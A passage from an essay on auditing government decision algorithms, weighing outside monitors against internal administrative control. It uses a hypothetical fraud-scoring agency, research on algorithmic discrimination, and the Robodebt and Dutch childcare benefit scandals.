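| What does the individual get? | Usually nothing directly | A corrected decision and the money owed |
| Can it stop the system? | Some regulators can, but auditors and researchers can only publish | Managers, ministers and courts can |

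Suppose the benefits agency stops 1,200 people's payments in a year, 240 of them because officials misread the rule on holiday pay. If 24 of those 240 people appeal and each hearing costs £500, the tribunal spends £12,000 to correct 24 decisions. The other 216 wrong decisions stand, and the agency may not notice that the 24 cases have the same cause.

An outsider could spend £20,000 to have 200 of the 1,200 cases decided again, at £100 each. She would find about 40 with the same mistake, enough to recognise a pattern. But she can't restore anyone's benefits. The agency has to search its files for the other 200 people affected and pay them what they are owed, and it may refuse.

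### The case that software is easier to audit

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove in screening decisions, such as hiring and college admissions, under American law. An employer accused of discrimination may lie about why she rejected someone, or she may not know, because people often choose automatically and construct the reasons afterwards.

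Their first premise is that an examiner can rerun the rule, although they describe it as mathematically impossible to work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. If she feeds last year's 100,000 claims into the benefits agency's model, she should get the same 5,000 names. Fifty officials asked to choose again might pick different people, or remember whom they picked before.

The second premise is that somebody has to write the objective down. A learning algorithm needs an outcome to predict, so an examiner can find out that a hiring tool predicts sales revenue and ask whether that was a reasonable choice. It is harder for an examiner to find out what a manager means when she says she hires for "promise".

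Third, an examiner can vary the inputs. At the benefits agency, the score selects 8% of foreign-born claimants and 4% of the others. Suppose the examiner sets everyone's number of address changes to zero and runs the model again. It now selects 1,400 of the 25,000 foreign-born claimants (5.6%) and 3,600 of the other 75,000 (4.8%). The gap has shrunk from four percentage points to 0.8, so most of it came through the address changes. She can then ask whether moving house is good evidence of fraud.

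Kleinberg and colleagues conclude from these premises that an examiner can trace a gap between groups to the choice of objective, the inputs or the rule itself, or to disadvantages that arose before anyone applied. This conclusion holds only if the law requires organisations to store every component, including the training data, and open it to examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

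They also claim that nobody can examine or experiment on human deciders in this way, which is a little too strong. Researchers vary the inputs to human decisions by sending employers matching résumés under different names, and a re-decision sample roughly reruns human decisions. But these methods give averages over many cases. They can't establish what one official would have done with one file if the claimant had been born elsewhere, which an examiner can find out in seconds with software.

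### Secrecy, new versions and the official's part

The argument is about what an examiner could do with full access, but examiners seldom have it. *The Automated State* (2024) summarises critics' fear of a "secret state" whose opaque and often proprietary systems can't meet basic demands for reasons. Half of the third-party auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues lacked the access they needed. A model that is easy to audit in principle may be harder to examine in practice than an official whom a tribunal can question.

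If the supplier updates the score during the year, an examiner can rerun February's claims in December only if the supplier has kept February's version. Someone has to require the supplier to keep it before the dispute begins.

A rerun also leaves out the human judgement and bureaucracy that shape the final decision. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months studying how an American child-welfare agency used four algorithms. They attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. They treat each decision as the joint product of the algorithm, the caseworker's judgement and the bureaucracy, including its laws, training and limited resources.

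Kleinberg and colleagues reply that proper records show exactly where a person overrode an algorithm. That is a real gain over a purely human process. But to find out why the official overrode one score and accepted the next, the examiner still has to ask the official, with all the difficulties that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

### Whether software faces a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors make the opposite complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, and nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain. On this view, software should similarly have to come with an account of which considerations counted and how, but not a complete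 account of its inner workings.

This argument is persuasive about explanations but not about testing, because a mistake in the software affects more people. If 50 officials each handle 2,000 claims, one official's odd belief about people who move house affects at most 2,000 people, and a claimant who appeals will probably meet an official who doesn't share it. The same mistake in the score affects all 100,000. Demanding more testing of software than of any one official is therefore not a double standard, though an agency also has little excuse for never testing its officials as a group.

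Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that automated systems should be compared with real officials, who get tired, hold prejudices and work in committees that can make matters worse, so a flawed system may still be an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on New York's decisions about whom to jail before trial, in which an algorithm could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, if judges had followed its advice.

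In many agencies, though, the alternative to an algorithm is a set of manual categories rather than an official's free judgement. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang find in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) that this is usually the case in American social policy. Officials decide which characteristics count, divide people into groups, and give some groups priority. Waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for funding schools both work this way.

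Before the benefits agency bought the score, it might have investigated everyone who had moved twice in a year. An examiner could rerun that rule and vary its inputs as easily as with the score, and could also read the rule itself. So the claim that software is easier to audit is strongest where the software replaces unrecorded human judgement, and weak where it replaces a written rule. The old rule may still have been cruder and less fair than the score, but finding out requires comparing their results.

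### Keeping some cases for people

*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes prospective benchmarking, in which an agency that adopts a tool keeps a random share of cases for the conventional human process and compares the results. For example, the US Social Security Administration could switch off its software for spotting errors in draft disability decisions in a random sample of cases. Because the cases are chosen at random, the two groups should be alike on average. Comparing this year with last year could mislead, because the claims and the managers may also have changed.

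Suppose the benefits agency sets aside 10,000 of its 100,000 claims at random. Without seeing any scores, experienced officials choose 500 of them to investigate. Of the other 90,000, the agency investigates the 4,500 with the highest scores. The investigators don't know how each file was chosen.

| | Officials choose | The agency uses the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Investigations | 500 | 4,500 |
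| Investigations that find fraud | 175 (35%) | 2,070 (46%) |
| Foreign-born claimants investigated | 150 of 2,500 (6%) | 1,800 of 22,500 (8%) |
| Other claimants investigated | 350 of 7,500 (4.7%) | 2,700 of 67,500 (4%) |

Investigations chosen by the score find fraud more often than those chosen by the officials, by 11 percentage points (probably between about 7 and 15, allowing for chance). Over 5,000 investigations, using the score would mean about 550 fewer honest people being investigated. The score also makes foreign-born claimants twice as likely as other claimants to be investigated, whereas the officials make them less than a third more likely. Neither result settles whether the agency should keep the score, but the agency can now compare the two options.

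In the 10,000 claims kept for officials, the agency finds 175 frauds, but it would probably have found 230 using the score. Testing whether the software works therefore means missing about 55 frauds a year.

Engstrom and Ho list other benefits. The results would show when a model is going out of date and give the agency a standard to hold a contractor to, even if the contractor keeps its design secret. The agency would also keep staff who know how to do the job without software.

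Engstrom and Ho also acknowledge that officials who have worked with a tool for years may come to look only for what it flags, so the agency needs people whose experience predates the tool. Officials who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the test cases, while those who like the software may copy its decisions. Working in teams should make this harder. They leave open how many cases to set aside, how often to repeat the test, and who decides whether to withdraw a tool.

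A more basic limit is that the benchmark depends on the quality of the human process. If investigators and software both treat an unanswered letter as fraud, the figures in both columns will look reassuring but be wrong. Deciding a sample of cases again with fresh evidence would reveal the error.

Engstrom and Ho point out that agencies also have little reason to look for their own failures. They cite Sunnyvale, California, which politicians praised in the 1990s for measuring its own performance. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and it later dropped the overall measure. An outsider should therefore draw the random sample for the benefits agency's test and fix the measures in advance, while officials still make the decisions.

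### Robodebt: what insiders knew

Australia's Robodebt scheme tested nearly every control in this comparison. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, used tax records to look for people who had earned more than they declared. The Royal Commission into the scheme describes the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If a person didn't explain a discrepancy, or confirmed the annual figure, the software spread their earnings evenly over the period their employer had given, often a whole year. It then compared the average for each fortnight with what the person had declared.

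The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would treat her as having hidden A$13,000, and the department would demand some of her benefits back. Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages led to the same kind of error.

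The human process that Robodebt replaced was slower but better. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment, and could ask employers for details. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week and expected recipients to find payslips themselves, some from five years earlier.

Robodebt's averaging rule was simple enough to audit without special skills, and the departments' own staff did so before it came into use. An analysis by Human Services in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with it.

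In February 2015 officials told the minister that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee a month later didn't mention averaging, and contained an assurance that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

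Staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with supervisors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

### The Ombudsman, the tribunal and the courts

After much bad publicity, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation on his own initiative in early 2017. This was close to an outside audit, and its scope included whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first sent him only a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns.

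The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised Robodebt's technical problems but accepted that its rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

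In March 2017, Terry Carney of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged annual income could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's orders in the cases it lost but went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients couldn't learn of them. An appeal would have made the case public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In August 2018 a law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised.

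Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The government recalculated Masterton's debt as nil, hoping to end her case, when it could have asked for a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone and settled Amato's case, with a declaration from the court that a debt based only on averaging had no adequate basis.

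The government later reported that it had refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and written off another A$1.751 billion. It had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million, according to the Attorney-General's Department. In November 2020, the government settled a class action for A$112 million in addition to the refunds. After claimants used the Royal Commission's evidence to challenge that settlement, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

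### Where an outside monitor could have caught it

| Point | Monitoring the process | Monitoring outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014, the design | Read the lawyers' advice | Ask for the test in which 95% of averaged debts differed |
| March 2015, the Cabinet proposal | Notice that averaging and the need for a new law had disappeared from the text | Nothing yet to measure |
| 2015, the pilots | Ask why staff shelved a written brief on the results | See that about 60% of people didn't respond, so averaging would be common |
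| Early 2017, the public outcry | Demand all the legal advice, with the instructions to the lawyers | Recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips |
| 2017–18, the tribunal rulings | Read the unpublished rulings and ask why nobody had appealed | Count how often the tribunal set aside averaged debts |

The entries on process assume that officials would have handed over the papers, but the Ombudsman's experience suggests they would not have. Cabinet papers are also confidential. An outside monitor without the power to compel evidence might have produced another favourable report.

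Measuring outcomes would have been harder to obstruct. If the 2014 result still held, a monitor who recalculated 20 randomly chosen debts from payslips could have expected to find about 19 wrong. Some might have been wrong by only a few dollars, but the check would still have shown that the method was inaccurate. The monitor would have needed the legal power to get payslips from employers, which Human Services had but seldom used once the scheme began.

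She would also have needed to measure how many people really owed the money. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the rest a 20% error rate. Both sides were counting debts that the department had raised, so a recipient who never opened the letter and received an averaged debt counted as a success.

The Ombudsman was independent of the department, but nearly all his evidence came from it. An outcome test result in early 2017 would have made it much harder for him to accept the department's assurances, though it could not have settled the legal question, which required somebody to read the Social Security Act.

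The Royal Commission had the powers he lacked in practice. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, but it reported in July 2023, three years after the scheme closed. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a body that would monitor automated decisions and audit their technical aspects and fairness. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules behind such decisions, that the tribunal publish its significant rulings, and that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

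### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded impossible repayments of childcare benefit. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare bill. It also used a risk model to choose applications for closer checks, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

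An all-or-nothing rule made by people ruined the families, some of whom software had selected. Auditors who examined only the model would have found the nationality indicator but missed the rule. A monitor who looked at outcomes would have seen families repaying tens of thousands of euros over minor faults.

As in Australia, insiders warned the administration. In 2017 one of its lawyers advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, and the National Ombudsman criticised it the same year. Neither ended the practice. The courts did worse than in Australia, since the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents, journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

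### Why neither can replace the other

Insiders detected faults in both affairs. In Australia, they found the problem before the scheme began. In the Netherlands, the administration's own lawyer sided in 2017 with parents who were already contesting the decisions. But the insiders had no way to get their findings past managers who didn't want them. An outside monitor with a right to see internal advice and test results can learn of such findings even when managers object, and managers who know this have less reason to suppress them.

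The affairs also show a weakness in remedies for individuals. Each time the tribunal corrected one person's debt, Human Services could comply and leave the rule unchanged. It tried to end Masterton's case by giving her what she wanted, which nearly prevented the ruling that hundreds of thousands of other people needed. Appeals protect everyone else only if someone outside the agency reads the decisions together and can ask why the agency hasn't changed its practice.

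Outside oversight depends on the administration just as much. Outsiders need its files to find a pattern, and its staff to reopen the cases. The government itself stopped Robodebt, on the advice of its own Solicitor-General and under pressure from two lawsuits. A critical report that no manager, minister or court acted on would have had no more effect than the earlier ones.

Administrative control may be nearly enough for some systems, such as the software that matches traffic fines to vehicles. No system is accurate enough for outside oversight alone to be sufficient. If the benefits agency stops 1,200 payments a year and 2% of those decisions are wrong, an auditor may well approve the system, but 24 people will still need someone who can give them their money back.
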